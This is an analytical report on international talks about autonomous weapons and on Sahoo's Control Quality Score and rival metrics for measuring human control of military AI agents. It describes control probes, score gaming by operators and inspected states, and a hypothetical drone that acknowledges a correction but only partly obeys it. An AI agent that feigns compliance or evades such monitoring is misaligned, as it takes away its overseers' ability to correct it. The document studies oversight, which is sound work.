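# International standards for measuring human control of military AI, and their use in arms-control verification

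## Human control of weapons: the draft rules and the proposal to measure it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without intervention by a human operator. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Most of the argument concerns human control, meaning the ability of responsible people to understand, direct, correct and stop a weapon system. Governments agree that people must keep some control, but disagree about how much, at which moment, and whether anyone outside the state that owns the weapon should have a say. In March 2026 Subramanyam Sahoo, a fellow in an AI safety research programme at Cambridge, proposed a way to express human control as a number and suggested that states standardise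 the method internationally.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid harming civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Those duties fall on people, and an autonomous weapon puts time between a person's last decision and the strike. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the weapon hits it. Autonomy appeals to militaries because of its speed. Singapore's delegate in Geneva pointed to air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*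 (2026).

### One drone, three programs

The same small drone, carrying a camera, a radio and an explosive charge, can be remotely operated or autonomous depending on its software. With the simplest software it is remotely operated, and a pilot watches the video and steers it into a vehicle. With a more elaborate program, the pilot marks the vehicle on a screen and the drone flies the last kilometre alone, so jamming the radio no longer saves the vehicle. People disagree about whether this second version is autonomous, because a person chose the target but a machine carried out the attack. With a third program the drone is autonomous. The pilot gives it a search area and a target description, and it attacks anything in the area that resembles a tank.

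An update can turn the first drone into the third overnight, and a bystander would see no difference. Partly for this reason, nobody can say with confidence how often armies have used autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of their deployment. Yet the news service Swissinfo reported that the UN and the ICRC, at a press conference in Geneva, could not confirm that anyone had ever used one. Swissinfo added that press accounts of AI-assisted Ukrainian drones do not rule out human control.

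### Standards, rules, verification and confidence-building

Suppose several states want every armed drone to break off an attack when its operator orders it to. A standard is an agreed document that fixes definitions, test methods or limits. Here it would define what counts as breaking off, and set how far away the operator stands and how much radio interference the testers apply, so that a measured time of two seconds to break off means the same thing in every laboratory. A state has to follow the standard only if a law, contract or treaty requires it.

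A treaty rule creates an obligation, for instance that no party may field a drone that takes longer than two seconds to break off an attack. Verification is how treaty parties check whether the others are meeting their obligations; inspectors might time the drone in a trial. A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that lowers suspicion without proving compliance, such as inviting a neighbour's officers to watch an exercise. States can have any of these without the rest. Engineers write many standards that no treaty mentions, and much of international humanitarian law has no inspectors to check compliance.

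### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the CCW body that drafts text on lethal autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, it adopted report CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 by consensus. The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", which are paragraphs that states could later turn into a treaty or something weaker.

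Paragraph 25 describes the weapons in question. Aurel Sari analyses its wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The experts settled on "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by an operator. The December 2025 draft, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), still required the combination to be "functionally integrated". Sari illustrates the difference with a weather station whose data a missile battery may use but does not need in order to fire. The older wording would have left the station outside the weapon system, but under the new wording that is less clear. The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, maintained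 that the two versions mean the same. Sari doubts it, because in a modern network the sensor that spots a target, the program that confirms it and the launcher that fires may differ from one engagement to the next.

That doubt matters for measurement because a score has to describe a specific thing being tested. If what belongs to the "system" changes with circumstances, testers must either try a great many combinations or pick one and hope it represents the others.

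According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch read out the understandings behind paragraph 25 shortly before the adoption. The criterion is what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function, and the group had considered and declined proposals based on either of those. Taken literally, this means that a drone carrying the search-and-attack program counts as an autonomous weapon even when a pilot is flying it by hand. In den Bosch also drew a distinction close to the disputed middle case. A weapon sent against a particular formation that personnel have picked out can fall outside the characterisation, but it stays inside if they have specified only a category, such as tanks, and the system chooses which tanks to attack.

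During the final week, the group changed "human judgement and control" in earlier drafts to "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate objected that the old phrase, presented as a single concept, could be read as implying a duty of ongoing control while the weapon operates. Israel holds that a state may exercise judgment through design, mission planning or the decision to activate the weapon. Singapore objected on similar grounds to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment for as long as the system runs, which it thought was at odds with autonomy. The ICRC, which wants strict rules, conceded part of the point. In its view, IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but it does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

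The delegates then disagreed about how binding the practical measures listed under this heading were. These measures cover matters such as the types of target and the area and duration of an operation. The ICRC considered all of them required as a minimum. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" risked making safeguards optional.

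The July 2026 draft contained more that could be measured than the final version does. According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and the surrounding paragraphs obliged states to test and evaluate their weapons, including in realistic and variable environments. Engineers already estimate quantities close to some of these properties. Reliability, for example, can be the share of trials in which a machine does what it should. Traceability means that records allow investigators to reconstruct what happened. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version no longer refers to any of the four properties, or to design and development. The organization names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

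In den Bosch presented the result a week later to the committee preparing the CCW's next review conference. According to his account in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the risk-reduction measures are now based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A tester could examine that understanding, perhaps by asking operators to predict what a weapon will do and counting how often they are right, but in den Bosch described no such procedure.

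He also did not mention a numerical limit or a means of verification when he went through the elements, which were the characterisation, the application of IHL, control and human judgment, risk reduction, and accountability. During the final week, the ICRC had likewise observed that the measures on control set no specific thresholds, such as a maximum permitted area or duration. Türkiye placed on record its understanding that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. By these accounts, the text sets no figure for inspectors to check and gives them no right to check one, so anyone who wants a control metric in the eventual instrument would have to add it.

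### The November mandate and the states behind it

The CCW's parties took up the elements at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and will decide only after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the verb "negotiate", and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

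Russia had set out its view in September, before the preparatory committee. Its delegate said that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence and that Russia sees no convincing argument for further preventive restrictions. Russia also expects the weapons to bring humanitarian advantages. The delegate called human control an important element in complying with IHL, but said its specific forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide". Of the statements in the debate, this is the hardest to reconcile with an international control metric, because a common metric would take at least part of that decision away from individual states. Russia can block such a metric in a body that works by consensus.

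The United States favoured voluntary, non-binding norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, JURIST reports. This position leaves more room for measurement than Russia's, since states can adopt a technical standard voluntarily. China welcomed the report, supported the continued development of rules for new technologies within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the group's work should not become the basis for any binding instrument.

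European governments hold different positions. The United Kingdom calls the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject and emphasized preserving the September consensus. It had argued in the GGE that direct human mechanisms are only some of the controls a state applies, and that what matters is human judgment about the anticipated effects of an attack, which the state then implements through control measures. Austria told the preparatory committee that the September outcome fell well below its expectations, with important paragraphs gone and a few delegations introducing fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted the elements to serve as the basis for treaty negotiations, and warned against many different national interpretations. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the Review Conference, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward".

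Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, 70 of them CCW parties with a vote. By the middle of the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots put the number at 98, but JURIST describes these as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, so the two counts may not measure the same thing. The ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear negotiating mandate. States on this side of the debate have asked for prohibitions and for meaningful human control. A numerical score has not been among their main demands, and some of them may well distrust one because a weapon's owner could use a passing score to claim that the weapon is lawful.

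### Sahoo's proposal and its three uses

Sahoo (2026) argues in *The Controllability Trap* that this diplomacy has established the principle of human control but left open how to achieve it for a particular machine. The paper concerns "agentic" systems, which build on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can interpret orders in ordinary language, make plans and use software tools. Sahoo proposes a Control Quality Score (CQS), which is the lowest of six component scores, each running from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control). The components cover matters such as whether an operator's correction changed what the system did. Software would recalculate the CQS throughout a mission and remove permissions as it fell. Between 0.4 and 0.6, for instance, the system could take only reversible actions.

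The international part of the proposal is one sentence long: "CQS metrics should be standardised internationally for mutual assessment, treaty verification, and confidence-building." Sahoo also lists a few related measures, including an unspecified minimum CQS for conventional operations and a ban on agentic autonomy in nuclear decisions. International bodies would set norms and verify compliance, but Sahoo does not explain how they would test a foreign system. The paper follows the score through a hypothetical mission with eight surveillance drones, and Sahoo acknowledges that the six metrics still need calibration against evidence. Very little literature addresses the proposal directly. Most of the relevant work concerns other subjects, such as weapons law, nuclear inspections or machinery testing.

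The proposal and the GGE's text only partly overlap in the systems they cover. The text covers any lethal combination with the right capability, including weapons far simpler than Sahoo's agents. Sahoo writes that a drone following fixed waypoints cannot misinterpret an instruction. A score for interpreting instructions is therefore of little use for such a machine. The surveillance drones in Sahoo's example carry out no attacks, so they fall outside paragraph 25 unless they form part of a weapon system.

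Another, more fundamental mismatch is that the CQS tracks control from minute to minute while a system operates, whereas Israel, Singapore and Türkiye all deny that the law requires continuous control. Even the ICRC asks for control over effects, which a commander might secure before launch by choosing an empty stretch of sea and a short time limit. A weapon used in that way could be lawful despite a poor CQS. An excellent CQS also doesn't rule out civilian deaths, since the operator could order the weapon to kill civilians.

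Sahoo names three uses for the standardised score without defining them, and they place different demands on a metric. In mutual assessment, two states examine each other's systems, or exchange results from their own, to see how firmly people control them. This requires comparable scores, which the CQS in its present form would not supply because each state chooses some of its constants. One component measures how much a system has left of its allowance for irreversible actions, which the commander sets. It equals 1 minus the amount used divided by the allowance. A drone that has used 2 of 5 units scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. An identical drone that has done the same things under a commander who allowed 10 units scores 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. If the other five components are higher, these are also the overall scores, and the more permissive commander appears to have better control. A standard could correct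 this fault by fixing the allowance for each type of mission, if states could agree on the types.

Treaty verification requires numbers that an opponent cannot fake. Sahoo mainly considers manipulation by an enemy who feeds a system false data to lower its score and trigger the restrictions. A state under inspection would want to raise the score, and it has better means of manipulating it. It holds the logs, prepares the system for the test, and can load other software after the inspectors leave. One of Sahoo's defences against the enemy is to conceal the exact thresholds and vary them at random within approved ranges. Inspectors would need to know those thresholds, and in arms control the inspectors may come from the enemy. Verification also requires an obligation to check compliance against, and a low score would not breach one if the GGE's work ends in a non-binding framework.

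Figures shared to build confidence can be useful even if other states cannot prove them in advance. Suppose a state tells its neighbour that its patrol drones turn for home within ten minutes of losing radio contact. If one later strays across the border and turns back after eight minutes, the neighbour has some reason to treat the incursion as a fault. A drone that flew on for an hour would discredit both the figure and the state that supplied it. Sahoo's suggestion of an incident-reporting system modelled on aviation is also meant to keep a loss of control from looking like deliberate escalation. States could begin such exchanges whatever legal form the instrument takes, but they would have to accept that an enemy could learn from the same figure how long a jammed drone may keep flying before it turns back.

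## Choosing what to measure: the Control Quality Score and its alternatives

Sahoo's Control Quality Score (CQS) combines six properties of an AI agent and its operator into a single number, whereas the time a drone takes to turn for home describes one behaviour of one machine. Other researchers add up weighted scores, time operators in simulators, or check whether a military has followed the right procedures. States that want a common metric have to choose one, because these methods can give different answers about which of two weapons people control better.

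### The six components of the CQS

Sahoo starts from six ways in which people can lose control of such an agent, and attaches a measurement to each.

The agent may misunderstand an order. To test for this before deployment, a panel of operators writes representative instructions and records the intended meaning of each. A red team (testers who play the enemy) surrounds the instructions with false intelligence and spoofed sensor data. Evaluators then compare the intended meaning with the agent's interpretation, which they infer from its actions and from any reasoning it writes out. They give each instruction a distance between 0 (same meaning) and 1 (completely different). Interpretive alignment is

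n1 = 1 − average distance

For four instructions with distances of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, n1 is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9. But an average can obscure a rare but severe misinterpretation. If the agent interprets 99 instructions perfectly and takes the hundredth to mean its opposite, n1 is still 0.99.

An agent may also acknowledge a correction and carry on much as before. The correction impact ratio is the change in behaviour that testers observe, divided by the change the operator intended. The second component compares this ratio with a target:

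n2 = min(ratio / target ratio, 1)

Epistemic divergence concerns beliefs. For each important assessment, such as whether a lorry carries weapons, the agent and the operator both state how confident they are. The component uses the largest gap between them:

n3 = max(1 − largest gap / maximum gap, 0)

If the agent is 90% sure about the lorry, the operator is 50% sure and the maximum gap is 1, then n3 = 0.6. The formula does not depend on who is right, so an operator can raise n3 to 1 by copying the agent's confidence figures.

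The irreversibility budget enters the score as the share of the commander's allowance that is still unused. Each action adds to the running total according to a rating, from 0 for reading a database to 1 for transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon:

n4 = max(1 − total used / allowance, 0)

Even a drone that follows every order uses up its allowance as it works. This component therefore measures how soon the drone must stop and ask for permission, not how well it has followed orders.

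Synchronisation freshness depends on when the operator last confirmed a summary of the agent's beliefs and plans:

n5 = max(1 − time since last synchronisation / maximum time, 0)

With a maximum of 60 minutes, the score for a drone that reports every 15 minutes drops to 0.75 just before each report. An operator can restore it to 1 by clicking "confirm" without reading the summary.

Swarm coherence, n6, is the share of agents in a group that both responded correctly to the latest control probe and are behaving consistently with their last confirmed orders. A control probe is a small, harmless instruction, such as tilting a secondary sensor, which the agent should be unable to tell apart from a routine command. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

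CQS = min(n1, n2, n3, n4, n5, n6)

### Eight drones at a river crossing

In Sahoo's invented mission, the eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. The numbers are also invented because the metrics have not yet been calibrated. Sahoo suggests calibrating them with AgentBench and ToolEmu, two research test suites for language-model agents.

| Minute | Interpretation | Correction | Beliefs | Irreversibility | Freshness | Swarm | CQS |
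|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 45 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 |

At minute 23 an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target near the river. Three drones treat the target as real, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. Five minutes later the commander orders all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. When the score reaches 0.58, the software limits every drone to reversible actions. At minute 33 the commander resets the third drone's beliefs about the target and has it rebuild them from approved sources, and the score rises to 0.71. After a routine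 synchronisation at minute 45, the score is 0.86, for which Sahoo gives no component values.

The numbers do not quite follow from the formulas. At minute 28 the correction ratio is 0.4 and the component is 0.67, which implies a target ratio of 0.6. But at minutes 0 and 33, the ratios of 0.92 and 0.88 go into the score unchanged, which implies a target of 1. With a target of 1 throughout, the score at minute 28 would be 0.40 instead of 0.58.

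The recovery to 0.86 is also puzzling, because it requires the irreversibility component to rise from 0.71, yet a running total cannot fall. Sahoo's appendix allows a commander to top up the allowance, but nobody does so in the story. Swarm coherence stays at 1.0 at minute 28 even though one drone in eight is not following its orders. It should presumably be 7/8, or about 0.88, though this would not change the overall score.

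Because of these small errors, a reader who recalculates the scores from the formulas will not reliably get Sahoo's results. That is tolerable in an illustration, but a standard is meant to let different people get the same results.

### What the minimum leaves out

Taking the minimum did not capture the combined effect of the two failures at minute 28, when the drone both held a false belief and resisted correction, though Sahoo says it did. The score was 0.58 because the belief component was 0.58. It would have been the same if the drone had obeyed the correction completely, raising the correction component from 0.67 to 1.0. A mission with one component at 0.58 and five perfect ones would also get the same score as this one, in which several components had fallen.

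Using the minimum does ensure that a strength in one area cannot conceal a failure in another, which is reasonable for safety. A drone that understands every order but ignores every correction should not receive a middling score. In Sahoo's proposal, the commander would also see all six components on a dashboard, and so would lose little information. A foreign government that received only the overall score would lose much more.

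Taking the minimum also makes measurement error look like poor control. Suppose all six components are truly 0.8, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the six readings will average about 0.74, because the rule always selects the reading with the lowest error. If the six readings are averaged instead, positive and negative errors tend to cancel, and the expected score stays at 0.8. Under the minimum, two equally controllable drones could therefore receive different scores because one laboratory had noisier instruments.

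### A weighted sum, and how strengths offset weaknesses

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, take the other common approach. They score five aspects of control from 0 to 1 and add them up with weights:

score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

The aspects are meant for malicious software that chooses its own targets within a state's authorisation, but they would apply to a drone as well. Understanding is 0 if nobody documented the system's behaviour before deployment, and 1 if the state has characterised it across all the conditions of use. Prediction is 1 if the state can list the possible targets in advance. Override is 0 if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if the abort command needs a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can always stop the system.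 Time depends on how long an action is visible to the operator before it becomes irreversible. Audit is 1 if the system logs every action and a body outside the unit can review the logs.

The researchers scored eleven cyber operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states. NotPetya, the self-replicating program that caused about $10 billion of damage in 2017, scored 0.23. Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian centrifuges, scored 0.44. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that kept access to American infrastructure networks for at least five years, scored highest of the eleven, at 0.66. A hypothetical defensive system with a legal review, full logs and an off switch scored 0.91.

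In a weighted sum, a strong dimension can offset a weak one, as Nayak and colleagues show in a footnote. A system with an override score of 0.60 and perfect scores elsewhere gets 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88, just above the pass mark of 0.875 in their main example. They conclude that assessors must also check each dimension against its own minimum. The same formula allows more extreme cases. An otherwise perfect weapon that gives its operators no time to intervene scores 0.90 and passes. An otherwise perfect weapon with no means of aborting scores 0.70, which is more than any of the real operations scored.

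The two methods can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose drone A scores 0.9 on four of the five dimensions but 0.4 on override, because jamming often blocks the abort command. Drone B scores 0.7 on all five.

| | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, prediction, time, audit | 0.9 each | 0.7 each |
| Override | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Weighted sum | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 |

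The weighted sum puts A first and the minimum puts B first. It would be hard to call either ranking wrong in general.

 

A may be the safer weapon over an empty stretch of sea, where the operators know what it will do and have little reason to recall it. Its unreliable abort command matters more near a town. The weights matter too, because the weighted sum also favours B if override carries more than 0.40 of the total. Nayak and colleagues varied that weight from 0.15 to 0.45 to see whether their conclusions held, so the reversal falls within the range they tested.

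In the published scores, the order of two real attacks depends on the method. NotPetya ranks slightly above Triton, an attack on the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant, by weighted sum (0.23 to 0.21), but below it when each is ranked by its lowest dimension (0.15 to 0.18). The method makes no difference when one system is better on every dimension. The hypothetical defensive system scores at least 0.85 on every dimension, and no real operation scores above 0.70 on any, so the defensive system ranks first under any set of weights and under the minimum.

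Nayak and colleagues call their weights illustrative and say they found no published survey of experts that would supply better ones. To check whether other raters would arrive at similar scores, they gave the scoring rules and short case summaries to three separate instances of a language model. The three agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. But copies of one model are likely to share the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent raters would be. The instances also scored the hypothetical system lower than the researchers did, at between 0.80 and 0.82 instead of 0.91, which changes its result from a pass to a fail.

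### Measuring the operators

Most of the data in the CQS comes from the machine. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, pay more attention to the operator. Four of their measures are directly relevant to control: the time available to intervene, the rate of successful overrides, situation awareness and workload.

The time available to stop an attack means little unless it is compared with the time needed to stop it. Suppose a drone displays its chosen target 20 seconds before the attack can no longer be stopped. In a simulator, a typical operator takes 12 seconds to notice a mistake and order an abort, and the radio link and the drone take another 3, leaving 5 seconds to spare. An operator who is watching four drones and needs 18 seconds will be too late, because the total is then 21 seconds. Nayak and colleagues' time dimension covers only the 20 seconds available.

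The override success rate depends on what testers count. If they plant 50 wrong targets, operators notice 40 of them and order an abort, and the drone breaks off 38 times, the rate is 38/40 = 95% of the orders given, but 38/50 = 76% of the mistakes. The higher figure measures how reliably the drone carries out abort orders, while the lower one measures how well the operators and the drone together prevent a wrongful attack. IDA, an American defence research institute, favours the second kind of measurement. It argues that testing the human and the machine separately is not enough, and that evaluators also need objective, quantitative measures of the team that relate to its mission. *Team Metrics* (2024) extends the argument to several people controlling several drones, and adds the coordination among them to what should be measured.

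To measure situation awareness, testers can freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask the operator where the vehicles are and what the drone will do next. To measure workload, they can use a questionnaire or add a small second task and see how much the operator's performance on it suffers. These measures help to show whether an override failed because the operator did not know where the drone was, which calls for a better display, or because the operator knew but was too busy, which calls for fewer drones. But the results depend on who takes the test, so a state that wanted a good score would send its best crew.

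### NATO's six dimensions

NATO researchers have worked on the same problem for years. An exploratory team described six dimensions of human control: freedom to choose among courses of action, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to do so, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do. Boardman and McNeish stress in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that each dimension is a matter of degree. The NATO team had therefore stopped treating control as either present or absent before Sahoo's work, although it did not put numbers on its dimensions. Sahoo nevertheless presents continuous measurement as a departure from a field that treats control as all or nothing.

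A later NATO task group drafted sample technical requirements from the six dimensions. One would require a system to give a trained person "sufficient time" to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. The group put "sufficient time" in square brackets for each project to replace with a measurable criterion and a test. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026), the group's report, which NATO released in January, presents 17 approaches to maintaining control, from technical design to training, and treats control as something a whole organisation must keep up throughout a system's life. By these accounts, the work describes well what to measure but leaves others to set the numbers. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025) likewise found it unclear how to turn the concept into requirements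 that engineers can verify.

Four of the six NATO dimensions concern what the operator understands, can predict or has time for, and the CQS measures none of these directly. Epistemic divergence shows whether the operator and the agent agree, but both may be wrong. Synchronisation freshness shows when the operator last confirmed a summary, but not whether the operator understood it.

Boardman and McNeish describe a danger that diplomats call nominal human control, in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has too little time or understanding to affect the outcome. Such a person could keep a high CQS by copying the agent's confidence figures and confirming every summary, while the software sent its harmless probes and the drones obeyed them. Sahoo acknowledges that the demands on operators need study, but the score has no component for them.

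### Checklists of process

Supervision during an attack is sometimes impossible. Boardman and McNeish give the examples of jammed communications, defences that must react faster than people can, and more machines than the available staff can watch. People then have to exercise control before the attack, by setting limits on area, duration and permitted behaviour.

A checklist can include such limits, which the CQS largely misses. Boardman and McNeish reproduce a grid from Verdiesen and colleagues that sorts the means of oversight by layer (governance, socio-technical and technical) and by period (before, during and after deployment). An assessor could ask whether lawyers reviewed the weapon, whether operators trained on it, whether someone monitors it for unexpected behaviour and whether anyone investigates incidents. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022)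 builds a framework around awareness, weaponeering (choosing and configuring a weapon for its target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. Because there are several such schemes, Calvert (2025) proposes common principles to reconcile them.

Assessors can apply a checklist to almost any weapon, including simple ones that never interpret an instruction. But a careful legal review and a perfunctory one both get a tick. If the assessor counts the ticks, the checklist also becomes a weighted sum with equal weights and has the same fault, since a weapon could score 19 out of 20 without a working abort command.

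### What a foreign inspector could observe

The easiest measure for an outsider to check is whether a system obeys a correction. Inspectors could ask the host's operator to call off a simulated attack while they follow the drone with their own cameras and time its response. They could test a swarm in a similar way, by ordering eight drones to turn and counting how many do. The host could still present specially prepared drones, but it would have to make them turn.

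Interpretive alignment is harder to verify. Inspectors could bring their own instructions and watch what the agent does, but realistic instructions would reveal how the host fights, and the agent's written reasoning would reveal more. Epistemic divergence depends on confidence figures inside the software, which the host could change without altering the drone's visible behaviour. Synchronisation freshness and much of the irreversibility component come from the host's own logs. An inspector who received only these figures would have to trust the host to report them accurately.

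The human-factors measures fall in between. Inspectors can time an operator's reactions in a trial, but workload questionnaires depend on honest answers, and the host could coach its crew. To check a checklist, inspectors would need documents, some of them secret, and a signed record of a legal review is weak evidence that the lawyers took it seriously.

Nayak and colleagues scored the cyber operations as outsiders without any access, using public technical reports and government statements. Where these lacked information, they used the lower end of the scale, so a secretive state with good control gets a poor score. This is an unfair description of the weapon, but it might be useful in a treaty because a state could improve its score by revealing more.

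The best candidates for use between rivals are the share of mistaken attacks that operators stop and the time they take to stop them. Both relate to something people care about, and inspectors could witness the final result. But they cover only part of human control, and are of little use for a weapon whose operators exercise control entirely before launch. For such a weapon, inspectors could compare the operators' predictions with what it does in trials. A standard could present these results side by side and set a separate threshold for each, which would avoid having to combine them into one score by taking either the lowest or a weighted sum.

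### Whether a number can express control

A more basic objection is that human control is a legal and moral judgement, which no number can capture. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose account Nayak and colleagues take as their starting point, hold that a system is under meaningful human control when it responds to the relevant human reasons and its results can be traced to a person who understood what it could do. Whether a commander's reasons for an attack were good depends on the target, the civilians nearby and the alternatives, none of which is measured by a ratio of observed to intended movement. Critics can also point out that a precise figure looks more authoritative than it is, and that officers may stop thinking once the display shows 0.86.

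The usual reply is that a number can be evidence for a judgement without replacing it. A court would want to know a driver's speed, even though speed does not settle whether the driving was reckless. If a commander sent a drone into a town knowing that abort orders failed in four trials out of ten, that failure rate would be highly relevant to whether the commander took proper precautions. Nayak and colleagues accept this limit, writing that passing their threshold is not "a certificate of compliance". Sahoo calls the question of whether a system has meaningful human control unanswerable, and hopes to ask instead how good the control is at a given moment and whether "it is sufficient" for the context. Deciding whether it is sufficient still requires a judgement about law and morality.

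The reply works while the number is only evidence, but it weakens once a treaty gives the number legal force. Nayak and colleagues propose such a treaty clause themselves. It would make a state responsible for the harm its autonomous cyber weapon causes, unless the state could show that the weapon's score was above the threshold at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the programmed limits. A state accused of wrecking a hospital's computers would then have a strong interest in whether the weapon scored 0.8 or 0.9 on the override dimension, and the overall score would still depend on weights the researchers chose for illustration.

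## Writing a test procedure that gives every state the same score

Two laboratories can apply the same Control Quality Score (CQS) formulas to the same drone and get different scores, because the formulas contain quantities that somebody has to choose or judge. Sahoo divides those choices among developers, procurement agencies, commanders and national regulators. States that want comparable results would have to agree on at least seven matters in advance.

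| Matter to settle | Who decides in Sahoo's proposal |
|---|---|
| Distance between intended and actual meaning | Evaluators, with a formula that Sahoo leaves open |
| The space in which testers measure behaviour | Also left open |
| Irreversibility value of each action | Developers, within national regulators' minimum standards |
| Constants that convert measurements to a scale from 0 to 1 | Procurement agencies and commanders, where Sahoo names anyone |
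| Scenarios | Procurement agencies, with a panel of operators and a red team |
| Operators | No rule for choosing them |
| Language of command | Whatever the operators normally use |

### Turning meaning and behaviour into numbers

Suppose an operator orders a drone not to fire near a bridge until a convoy has crossed. The drone doesn't fire on the bridge but shoots at a vehicle on the approach road. One evaluator divides the order into an action, a place and a time, finds an error in the place, and records a distance of 1/3. Another reasons that the mistake could have killed people in the convoy, and records 1. If the drone interprets nine other orders perfectly, the first evaluator gives it 0.97 for interpretive alignment and the second gives it 0.90. Using software to compare the wording would not remove the problem, because a program may rate "until the convoy has crossed" and "once the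 convoy has crossed" as nearly identical.

People disagree even about much simpler questions of meaning. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three raters in each of five languages sort phrases such as "I think" by whether they express weak, moderate or strong certainty. They had chosen the raters for their accuracy in a trial round, but agreement still ranged from only 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A standard could narrow such differences with a long list of marked examples. It should also rely mainly on what the system does, since models' visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to how they interpret an order.

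Behaviour seems easier to measure, but testers must decide which behaviour counts. For the drone that resisted correction in Sahoo's river-crossing mission, a laboratory that measures sensor time gets a correction ratio of 0.4. If the drone has also flown 900 of the 1,000 metres the commander wanted, a laboratory that measures position gets 0.9.

The ratio has a further fault, because Sahoo defines the change in behaviour as a distance, and a distance has no direction. A drone that turns 30 degrees right when its operator wanted 30 degrees left has changed course by the intended amount. Its ratio is 30/30 = 1, a perfect score. A standard could instead measure how much closer the correction brings the drone to the intended behaviour:

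effect of correction = 1 − (distance from intended behaviour afterwards / distance before)

The drone that turned the wrong way was 30 degrees from the intended course and is now 60 degrees from it, so it scores 1 − 60/30 = −1, which testers would record as 0. A drone that turned 12 degrees left would still be 18 degrees off and would score 1 − 18/30 = 0.4, the same as under Sahoo's formula. The new version also gives a lower score to a drone that turns much too far, which would score 1 under the original because that formula caps higher ratios at 1.

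For the irreversibility component, Sahoo gives values only for the two ends of the scale. Between minutes 23 and 28 of the mission, the component falls from 0.88 to 0.71. The allowance is 5 units, so repositioning a drone and transmitting its assessments used 0.85 units. A laboratory that gave those actions half the value would get a component of just under 0.80 at minute 28. If nothing else changed, the overall score at minute 33 would also be just under 0.80 instead of 0.71. Testers also need a rule for what counts as one action. Sahoo adds up the values of separate tool calls, so a drone that packs ten reports into one call might use a tenth as much of its allowance as one that sends them one at a time.

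### Recalculating the river-crossing mission

Sahoo's software uses the score to determine what the drones may do, so a different constant can change the mission. Above 0.8 the drones operate normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8 the commander monitors them more closely. Between 0.4 and 0.6 they may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4 they may only hold position and protect themselves unless the commander authorises each further action. Below 0.2 they enter a safe state, for instance by returning to base.

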